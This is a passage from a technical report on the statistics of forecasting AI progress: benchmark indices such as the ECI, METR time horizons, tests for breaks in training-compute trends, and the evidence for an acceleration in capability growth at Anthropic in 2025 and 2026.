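Comparisons between models depend on the correlation between their measurement errors. Suppose two models have ECI values of 150 and 153, each with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the probability that the second model is really better is 86%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, most of the error cancels in the difference, and the probability is 99%. With a Bayesian fit, the analyst can estimate this probability by calculating the share of sampled parameter sets in which the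 second model is ahead.

A forecaster can use the sets in the same way, by fitting a trend line to each one. The spread of the slopes reflects measurement error, including errors that models share. The forecaster still has to simulate future shocks with an estimate of K, because the spread does not include them.

The new intervals also depend on assumptions about the scores. The statistical model describes scores with a beta distribution, which causes problems at exactly 0% or 100%, so analysts have to replace a perfect score with one slightly below it. On the scale of the S-shaped curve, 99% corresponds to 4.6 units and 99.9% to 6.9, so the arbitrary choice of replacement can noticeably change the estimate for a strong AI model. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raised this problem two weeks after the change.

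Better statistics cannot correct biased scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only their best results. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis which found that scores also depend on how a tester runs the benchmark. Changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls its work, moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score on a programming benchmark by up to 15 percentage points. Companies that host open models also tended to serve new ones less reliably than established ones. Early tests may therefore underrate a new open model, which would bend the end of a trend downwards.

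### Benchmark tasks and real work

All these methods estimate how well models do on benchmarks, but many readers of the forecasts want to know how well models will do at real work. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while work often involves other people, unclear goals and results people disagree about. METR accepted much of this in its January note. None of its tasks then involved repeated exchanges with a person, and time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

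There is some direct evidence of a gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead the ECI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons on real research work are much shorter than METR's.

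No interval computed from benchmark data covers the gap between the benchmark and real work. METR's bootstrap resamples the existing tasks, so a kind of work missing from them can never appear. Its interval describes how the result might change with other tasks of the same kinds. A Bayesian model has the same limit because its only data are the benchmark scores. More tasks of the same kinds would narrow both intervals without making the benchmark more like real work.

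The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is constant. If time horizons on real work are always a tenth of those on the benchmark, they grow at the same rate and, with a doubling time of 131 days, reach any given level about 14 months later. If the gap is growing, time horizons on real work grow more slowly, and the forecast error increases with lead time. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Those data cover a few months at one company, too short a span to estimate a growth rate with any precision. To estimate a range for the gap, a forecaster needs repeated measurements of real work and benchmark results for the same models.

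## Changes of slope in training compute

The calculations so far all assume one slope for the whole record. If the slope has changed, the older models reflect a rate of growth that no longer holds, and using them can make a forecast worse.

Training compute has clearly changed pace at least once. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that it doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 (interval 17 to 29). It then doubled every 5.7 months until 2022 (interval 4 to 9), excluding a small group of very large models. The intervals are far apart, and starting the new era in 2012 instead of 2010 makes almost no difference. Possible changes since 2010 are smaller and much harder to distinguish from noise.

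### Fitting a line, a kink and a jump

To test for a break, the forecaster fits several shapes to the same data. If τ is the break date, the main ones are:

one line: log₁₀ C = a + b·t

kink: log₁₀ C = a + b·t, plus d·(t − τ) after the break

jump: log₁₀ C = a + b·t, plus j + d·(t − τ) after the break

Here d is the change in slope and j is a sudden change in level. The two lines of a kink meet at the break, but a jump allows a gap between them. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI also tried a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

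A kink has two more constants than a single line (d and τ) and a jump has three, so both always fit past data at least as well. The **Bayesian information criterion** (BIC) charges for the extra constants:

BIC = −2·ln L + k·ln n

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted shape, k is the number of constants and n is the number of data points. The shape with the lowest BIC is preferred. A difference of Δ points corresponds to odds of roughly e^(Δ/2) in favor of the shape with the lower BIC, so a two-point difference is weak evidence and a ten-point difference gives odds of about 150 to 1. With 333 models, an extra constant has to reduce the sum of squared residuals by about 1.7% before it lowers the BIC. When a series may have several breaks, the same method adds a fixed amount to the score for each one, which *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) calls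 a linear penalty.

Cross-validation directly measures how well a shape predicts data left out of the fit. In the tenfold version, the forecaster divides the models into ten groups, fits each shape to nine and predicts the tenth, until every group has been left out once. This is easier than forecasting, because the fit usually includes models released both before and after a left-out model. A shape can therefore do well in cross-validation and still extrapolate badly.

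A forecaster can estimate the uncertainty in the break date by repeating the search on many bootstrap samples and recording the best date each time. The interval for the later slope calculated from these samples includes that uncertainty. In *TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI systems' judgement about experiments, the interval for one doubling time after a break was 1.7 to 5.0 months, and fixing the break date narrowed it to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

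### Why a search for breaks tends to find one

The classic Chow test compares the fit of one line with that of two separate lines, one on each side of a date chosen in advance, which may or may not meet there. Forecasters rarely have such a date. *TasteVal* ran the test at every release date that left at least three models on each side, and placed the break where the test statistic was largest. But because of random scatter, a search like this will find an apparent change of slope in almost any series, even one whose underlying trend is constant.

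An ordinary p-value doesn't account for the forecaster's search for the date of a change. Suppose a forecaster is looking for a change in the level of a series that has no trend. A test that gives a false positive 5% of the time at one fixed date will give one about a third of the time if the forecaster can pick any date in the middle 70% of the record. To bring the rate back to 5%, the threshold for the test statistic has to rise from 3.8 to nearly 9.

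The BIC treats the break date like any other constant, although the date of a jump gives a search more freedom than the date of a kink. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, calculated the correct penalty for a related measure, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which normally adds 2 points per constant. The penalty should be 2 points for the date of a kink and 6 for the date of a jump.

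Wrong assumptions about the noise can also produce false breaks. If deviations are correlated, a run of models above the line looks like a change of slope. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) found that when the assumed noise model was wrong, all the standard penalties it tried led to many false breaks. In *Testing Parameter Stability*, O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) report that even thresholds that allow for the search perform poorly when data are highly persistent or the size of the noise varies. They recommend deriving the threshold from the series itself with a "wild bootstrap", which uses the fitted line and its residuals to simulate many series without a break, then runs the same search on each.

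### No robust break among all notable models

Epoch AI fitted all four shapes to the 333 notable models in its dataset from 2010 to May 2024. It chose the break date with the lowest BIC among those with at least ten models on each side, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

| Shape | BIC compared with one line | Cross-validation error (squared OOM) | Bootstrap samples that prefer it to one line |
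|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0 | 3.27 | – |
| Kink | +6.2 | 3.27 | 42% |
| Jump | +9.5 | 3.28 | 46% |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 3.24 | 24% |

The single line had the lowest BIC, and the fits had almost identical prediction errors. A typical error was 1.8 OOM, because notable models range from small academic systems to the largest in the world. Scatter this large can hide a moderate change of slope, and Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration. The kinked fit gave recent growth of 5.6-fold a year, but the interval ran from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold, because in some samples the break fell so late that the slope after it depended on only a few models.

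The bootstrap shares of 42% and 46% are not probabilities that a break occurred, because resampling favours shapes with more constants. It repeats some models, and the fit treats a pattern formed by the repeats as real evidence. The jump's BIC difference on the original data, +9.5, lies above its bootstrap interval of −13.1 to +9.0.

The result also depends on how heavily the criterion penalizes a break. Epoch AI's published p-values imply that it penalized the kink for three extra parameters and the jump for four. With the usual counts of two and three, the kink would have scored only about 0.4 points worse than the single line. The AIC would have favored the kink by about 7 points.

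The same figures show how searching for a date weakens the evidence for a jump. If Epoch AI had named December 2018 in advance, the improvement in fit from adding the jump would have had a p-value of about 0.001. When any date is allowed, an improvement of that size should appear by chance roughly 4% of the time, even if the deviations are independent.

Epoch AI has since fitted a single line to the training compute of 428 notable models, the latest from September 2025. The fitted growth rate is 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 5.2, although the headline on the same page gives 4.4-fold.

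### The ten largest models and the AlphaGo outliers

The evidence for a break is much stronger among models that were in the top ten by compute at release. A kink and a jump each beat the single line in every bootstrap sample. Epoch AI ran this analysis with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems DeepMind published in 2017. The last column of the table extends each growth rate for three years.

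| AlphaGo systems | Shape | Latest growth per year (90% interval) | BIC compared with one line | Three years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | One line | 5.3x (4.9 to 5.7) | 0 | 149-fold |
| Excluded | Kink | 4.2x (3.6 to 4.9) | −20.9 | 73-fold |
| Excluded | Jump | 4.8x (3.8 to 6.0) | −19.2 | 112-fold |
| Included | One line | 5.3x (4.9 to 5.7) | 0 | 146-fold |
| Included | Kink | 3.3x (2.8 to 4.1) | −37.9 | 37-fold |
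| Included | Jump | 4.4x (3.7 to 5.3) | −44.2 | 82-fold |

Epoch AI prefers the kinked fit that excludes the two AlphaGo systems, in which growth slows around January 2018 to 4.2-fold a year. It excluded them because they used most of their compute to simulate games to generate training data, which makes them unlike most modern AI models.

An earlier analysis, Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023), also found a slowdown. For models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, the BIC favoured a kink by 32 points, which, taken literally, means odds of about 9 million to 1.

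Such odds assume that deviations from the line are independent. A rough correction is to divide the improvement in fit by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between successive models. This is the factor by which correlation raises the variance of a slope. In Epoch AI's data without the AlphaGo systems, a correlation of a little over 0.4 would cancel the kink's advantage in BIC. Cross-validation also supports the break only weakly. In the same data, the kink reduces the squared error from 0.53 to 0.51, and the jump raises it to 0.54.

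The two AlphaGo systems barely affect the slope of a single fitted line, because they appeared near the middle of the record. They do add noise, raising the line's cross-validation error from 0.53 to 0.74. In a kinked fit, they pull up the point where the two lines meet, which makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. They also make the break date look more certain, narrowing its interval from almost three years to 13 months.

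Epoch AI's often-quoted comparison of 4.2-fold growth without the AlphaGo systems and 3.3-fold growth with them uses a kink in both cases. When the systems are included, however, the jump has a better BIC than the kink. It treats their extra compute as a temporary high level and puts later growth at 4.4-fold. A forecaster who chose the shape by BIC each time would get almost the same recent slope with or without the two systems. But the BIC can't be used to decide whether to exclude them, because it only compares shapes fitted to the same data.

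AlphaGo had already influenced growth estimates in both directions. An OpenAI analysis from 2018, when the AlphaGo systems were the latest in the record, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, compared later models with AlphaGo Zero and found a severe slowdown. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required about 100 times the compute used for GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues attributed both results to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. They instead placed AlphaGo in a separate group of large-scale models, whose compute doubled about every ten months, while other models kept their earlier pace. They chose the group's members by intuition and warned that its slower growth might be noise.

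The two systems may not have been outliers. Epoch AI's later data put AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Lyzhov's comparison, in which GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 300 times the later figure. That gap is well outside the 90% range that Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives even for estimates it labels speculative, which is a factor of 31 either way. At the later figure, AlphaGo Zero would have ranked about fifth among notable models when it appeared. The same two data points can therefore be treated as noise, as part of a change of regime or as measurement error, and each choice gives a different forecast.

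### Why catching up looks like faster growth

Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, about twice as fast as for notable models overall. For the ten largest language models, however, Epoch AI found that the trend changed slope around June 2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021). A trend line with a break improved on a single straight line in 98% of bootstrap samples. After the break, compute grew 5.0-fold a year (interval 3.1 to 7.3).

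Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started well below the largest AI systems and caught up with them around the time of GPT-3. While a group is catching up, its growth rate is the frontier's growth rate plus the rate at which the gap closes. In Epoch AI's data, the training compute of OpenAI's GPT series rose about 17,000-fold from GPT-1 in June 2018 to GPT-3 in May 2020, or 130-fold a year. Over the same two years, the record across all notable models rose only 36-fold, or 6-fold a year. The rest of the GPT series' growth came from closing a gap of nearly 500-fold, which could happen only once.

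A forecaster who extrapolated the growth rate of language models in 2020 would have assumed that this one-off gain would continue. Plotting these models against the overall frontier helps avoid that mistake by showing whether the gap is shrinking.

### What a missed or false break does to a forecast

Suppose training compute grows by 0.9 OOM a year for four years and then by 0.6 OOM a year for another four. If 40 models scatter around this path with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, a single line fitted to them will have a slope of about 0.75 OOM a year. Its residuals will have a standard deviation of about 0.35 OOM, so the break makes the noise look only slightly larger. But three years ahead, the line will be too high by 0.75 OOM on average, a factor of nearly six. The 95% prediction interval will contain the outcome only about half the time.

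With lasting shocks, the forecast starts from the latest value, which avoids part of this error. It will still be 0.45 OOM too high after three years, and the error grows by 0.15 OOM each year after that.

A false break has the opposite effect. Suppose the slope never changed, but the forecaster sees a break halfway through and uses only the last four years. The forecast remains unbiased if the choice of break date did not depend on the data, but the slope is less certain:

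| Type of shock | Record used | Standard deviation at three years | Parameter share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 8 years | 0.34 OOM | 20% |
| Fading | 4 years | 0.42 OOM | 50% |
| Lasting | 8 years | 0.61 OOM | 27% |
| Lasting | 4 years | 0.69 OOM | 43% |

Forecasters usually find the break by searching for the date at which the slopes differ most. This search makes the estimated change of slope too large on average, so a false break also biases the forecast.

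A real break can be too small to be worth modelling. When shocks persist and the break is halfway through a record of m years, using the whole record gives a smaller expected squared error than using only the years after the break, unless the slope changed by more than 2K/√m. With K = 0.3 OOM and eight years of data, that threshold is 0.21 OOM a year.

Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the ten largest models grew 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020 and 4.2-fold a year after 2018, a slowdown of 0.22 OOM a year. The true slowdown was probably somewhat larger, because the two periods overlap. But if shocks last and K is 0.3, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.16 OOM a year between growth before and after 2018, which is not far below the estimate. Whether the slowdown should be read as a change of regime therefore depends partly on how long shocks last, which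 can't be determined from short series.

### Growth rates in November 2026

Epoch AI's estimate that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year is based on a single trend for the whole period since 2020. That starting date excludes most of the faster growth before growth slowed in 2020.

By contrast, Epoch AI presents the fall in the growth of quarterly chip sales, from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since, as a change of regime. It describes 2023 as a surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by Nvidia's new H100 chip. In January 2026, Epoch AI still fitted a single trend of 3.3-fold growth a year to sales since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average about 3.3-fold a year. Over three years, sales would grow 36-fold at the single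 trend's rate and 16-fold at the later regime's rate.

Growth may have slowed again since 2024. Epoch AI reports some evidence of a slowdown but says it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Chip sales are also uneven from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

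Training compute can grow faster than chip sales if the largest training runs take a rising share of the world's chips, last longer or use chips more efficiently. The leading companies are taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while newly installed computing power worldwide grew 2.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power that year, so they had room to expand. Their rising share will add less to growth as it approaches its limit.

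The training-compute series may be slow to show a change of slope. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run grew 5-fold a year, it would exceed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. But Costa's audit found no compute estimates for closed systems from 2026, so the lack of a new record is not evidence of a slowdown, and the series cannot rule one out.

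## Whether capability growth has changed pace

Capability growth can speed up or slow down even when training compute grows at a steady rate, because capability also depends on algorithms, training data and the compute a model uses to answer. The ECI and METR's time horizon both started rising faster in 2024, and Anthropic's internal results point to a further acceleration since late 2025. However, these series are short, and whether the best fit contains a break often depends on a handful of models.

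### The break in 2024

Epoch AI puts the break in the ECI at around April 2024. The frontier rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards. Over three years, the faster rate adds 45 points rather than 24, a gap of about four doublings of the time horizon at five points per doubling. METR's series has a similar break in October 2024, after which growth was 40% faster.

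Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. Estimated break dates are often uncertain by a year or more, so this gap is only weak evidence against the idea that these changes caused the acceleration.

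The slope before the break depends on less reliable data. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 but advises caution with values from before 2023. The early slope covers only 28 months, so an error at the start has a large effect on it. If the earliest values are four points too high, the frontier rose by nearly 10 points a year before the break, and the later rate is about 1.5 times that instead of nearly double.

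### Eight curves tested on later data

A line with one break is not the only curve that speeds up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, where y is the capability measure and t is the time since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
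| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Constant on each side of the break |
| Log-augmented | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Speeds up by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speeds up at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Speeds up by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

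Epoch AI fitted these curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. It prepared each series in four ways. One used only models that set a record at release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record into a daily series by either carrying the last value forward or drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line version keeps a period with many releases from looking like faster progress.

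The scoring imitated real forecasting:

1. Fit each curve to the data up to an early cutoff, such as June 2024 for the ECI or January 2024 for the time horizon.
2. Predict the later values and calculate the typical error over the next six months.
3. Add one observation to the data and repeat until the end of the series.
4. Leave out single observations, or blocks of the daily series, and see whether a different curve comes out best.

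This is a harder test than ordinary cross-validation. Epoch AI also calculated errors for the next observation alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months, but chose six months in advance as the main measure.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the approach that performed best fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. For any single measure, however, several other accelerating curves performed nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

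WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single line fitted it best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Laboratories have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may explain the steady growth. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might not show a break even if one occurred.

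Epoch AI chose the reasoning split after seeing that it mattered. A forecaster outside the laboratories could not have proposed it in June 2024, because no company had released a reasoning model. The three accelerating measures also overlap, since FrontierMath results count towards both the mathematics index and the ECI. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

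### How soon a new slope becomes visible

Some forecasters expect a sudden acceleration if AI automates AI research. Ho and colleagues built the statistical method behind the ECI partly to detect such accelerations, and they concluded that it can. How long detection takes depends on the size of the acceleration, the noise and how long shocks last.

As an illustration, suppose the frontier rises by 8 points a year and then speeds up on a known date. Six models a year scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of s = 2 points, and these deviations fade at once. If d is the increase in slope and xᵢ is the time from the break to model i, the average test statistic is:

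z = d·√(Σxᵢ²)/s

A forecaster needs an average z of about 2.8 to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If shocks last, only the total growth since the break matters, and z after t years is d·√t/K. The table uses K = 3 points a year, close to the yearly variation that a scatter of 2 points would produce.

| Change in slope | Time to detect if shocks fade | Time to detect if shocks last |
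|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 points a year | 8 months | 13 months |
| 8 to 12 points a year | 12 months | 4.4 years |

A forecaster who doesn't know when the pace changed, or is unsure of the earlier slope, will need longer to detect the change. An acceleration half as large takes one and a half times as long to detect if shocks fade, and four times as long if they last. A doubling of pace should therefore be detectable within about a year, while a 50% increase could take years to prove.

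### What one high score can mean

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored far above the trend. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, few results connect this index to the public one, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

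To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one line to the earlier part of its index and another to the later part. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one. This **slope ratio** is 1 if the pace has not changed. The result for Mythos Preview depended heavily on where the break was placed, according to the figures in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*:

| Break placed at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
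|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows. The later slope changes so much because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Over two months, an error of 2 points in one score changes the slope by 12 points a year.

A single high score could reflect noise, a one-off jump or a change in slope. If it is noise, later models will return to the old trend line. If it is a one-off jump, perhaps because the model is unusually large, later models will stay above the line by a constant amount. If the slope has changed, the gap will keep growing. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend. A new model released a year after Mythos Preview would be on the old line if the score was noise, 5.8 points above it if there was a one-off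 jump, and about 19 points above it if the slope changed, assuming the slope ratio of 1.86.

Whether noise could explain a 5.8-point deviation depends on how closely earlier models followed the trend. Anthropic fitted its line to only eight models. If they scattered around it by 2 points, a 95% prediction interval for the next model would be about ±6 points, and Mythos Preview would fall just inside. If they scattered by 1 point, the interval would be about ±3 points, and Mythos Preview would fall well outside.

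The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was close to the old trend. Anthropic puts it 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. This made a general change of slope less likely but did not lower the slope ratio. The ratio is calculated only from record holders, so it can leave out models that suggest a return to trend, as it did with Opus 4.7, which scored below Mythos Preview.

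Results on other tests were also mixed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, so an error in testing Mythos Preview is unlikely to explain its whole lead. But *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview's score on a Microsoft cybersecurity benchmark was almost exactly in line with the existing trend.

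The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are both ambiguous. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success but about on trend at 80%. Todd also reported that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public ECI, while Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both claims came from the same Anthropic data.

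*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also converted the jump on Anthropic's index into METR's units and got 2.86 doublings, which would have raised the time horizon from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. That figure was too high, since METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's tasks do not measure such long time horizons reliably, but the difference is a reason not to convert a jump on one index into another's units.

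### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

Mythos Preview alone could not show that capability growth had sped up, but later models provided that evidence. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. On Anthropic's index, capability had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it.

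The data included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the ratio at 1.7 before METR added the new models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in the newsletter thezvi that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with the pace otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule this out. The evidence for a faster pace rather than a single jump therefore comes largely from models that outsiders cannot test.

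A year of data is enough to detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth at Anthropic. If the earlier slope was 14 points a year and lasting shocks have a K of 3 points, a doubling would usually be detectable in less than five months, while a 30% increase would take about four years to detect.

METR's staff think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, that range is about a third wider than the confidence interval, and it allows for doubts that the fit to the index leaves out. Some METR researchers disagreed with one another about how to interpret the evidence.

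METR suspects that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, which serves as the baseline, may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the measured one, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which would exaggerate progress on other work. METR also gives reasons why the estimate could be too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the German version of the report published on uncutnews.ch, lists signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and cases in which the index grew more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

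METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although it calls this figure very uncertain. According to *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic had credited human research for the bend in the capability trend that appeared with Mythos Preview. Both explanations can be right, because METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

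In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no acceleration in capability growth. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment and did not treat it as the start of faster growth.

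The two reports can both be right, because each describes one company on its own scale, but together they make it risky to apply Anthropic's ratio to the whole industry. But an industry frontier can speed up even if no company does, because the fastest-growing company eventually sets all the records. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 as Anthropic's share increased.

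### Why equally good curves diverge

Different curves can fit the same record equally well but give very different forecasts. Moss showed this in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a Bayesian model that estimates the difficulty of METR's tasks and the growth of AI ability together, with four possible growth curves. On a log scale of ability, the curves were a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling.

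The four curves predicted left-out results almost equally well. The next table gives the mean dates, with 95% credible intervals, at which the time horizon reaches two very long levels. Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures group associates that level with an automated coder in one of its forecasts.

| Curve | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
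| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Among the three curves without a ceiling, the mean dates differ by 10 months at the lower level and by 31 months at the higher one. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. All the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's human task times as exact.

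Simple algebra explains the pattern. Suppose the true trend is a quadratic with curvature c, and a forecaster fits a straight line to evenly spaced data over a span of T years. The typical difference between the two curves within the data is c·T²/√180. At a lead time of h years, the difference is:

c·(h² + T·h + T²/6)

With a span of three years and a typical difference of only 0.1 OOM within the data, the curves separate as follows:

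| Lead time | Difference between curves | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 OOM | 7 |
| 2 years | 1.7 OOM | 52 |
| 3 years | 2.9 OOM | 810 |

If 15 models scatter around the trend by 0.3 OOM, a test for curvature will usually miss a difference of 0.1 OOM between a straight line and an accelerating curve. Fitting the line's height and slope keeps it close to the curve within the range of the data, but the two can diverge beyond it. Similarly, Epoch AI's test could not single out one accelerating curve because most of the candidates give similar predictions over six months.

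A ceiling is just as hard to see in advance. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, so a series at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time extends about 20% below and above its estimate, so a 10% slowdown would be hard to detect.

A METR researcher replied to Moss that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record best. Moss added the older models and again found little difference in fit. The longer record also had a visible kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly, but Moss did not test a line with a break.

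The same exchange included a larger disagreement about the level of the 80% time horizon. Moss allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length and estimated a horizon of about 5 minutes for a recent model, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their method already captures much of this variation. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's. In Moss's calculations, the lower level delays reaching an 80% time horizon of one month by 11 to 20 months but does not change the pace of progress.

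### The predicted plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the case for an approaching ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. The paper presents the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

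The error measure Ge and colleagues chose strongly influenced their result. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a given percentage error counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself. On that measure, missing a three-hour time horizon by 10% counts about twenty times as much as predicting a time horizon of zero for GPT-4, whose measured value is four minutes. Their fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models. It had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to curves fitted in other ways.

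Later models have already exceeded this curve's ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a time horizon of about three hours, so the ceiling could not be much above six hours. METR's interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours. Earlier evidence also cast doubt on the curve. The 15 models did not include Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR had estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

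Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with a later plateau. It treats capability as the product of a base model and a reasoning component, each with its own logistic curve:

time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

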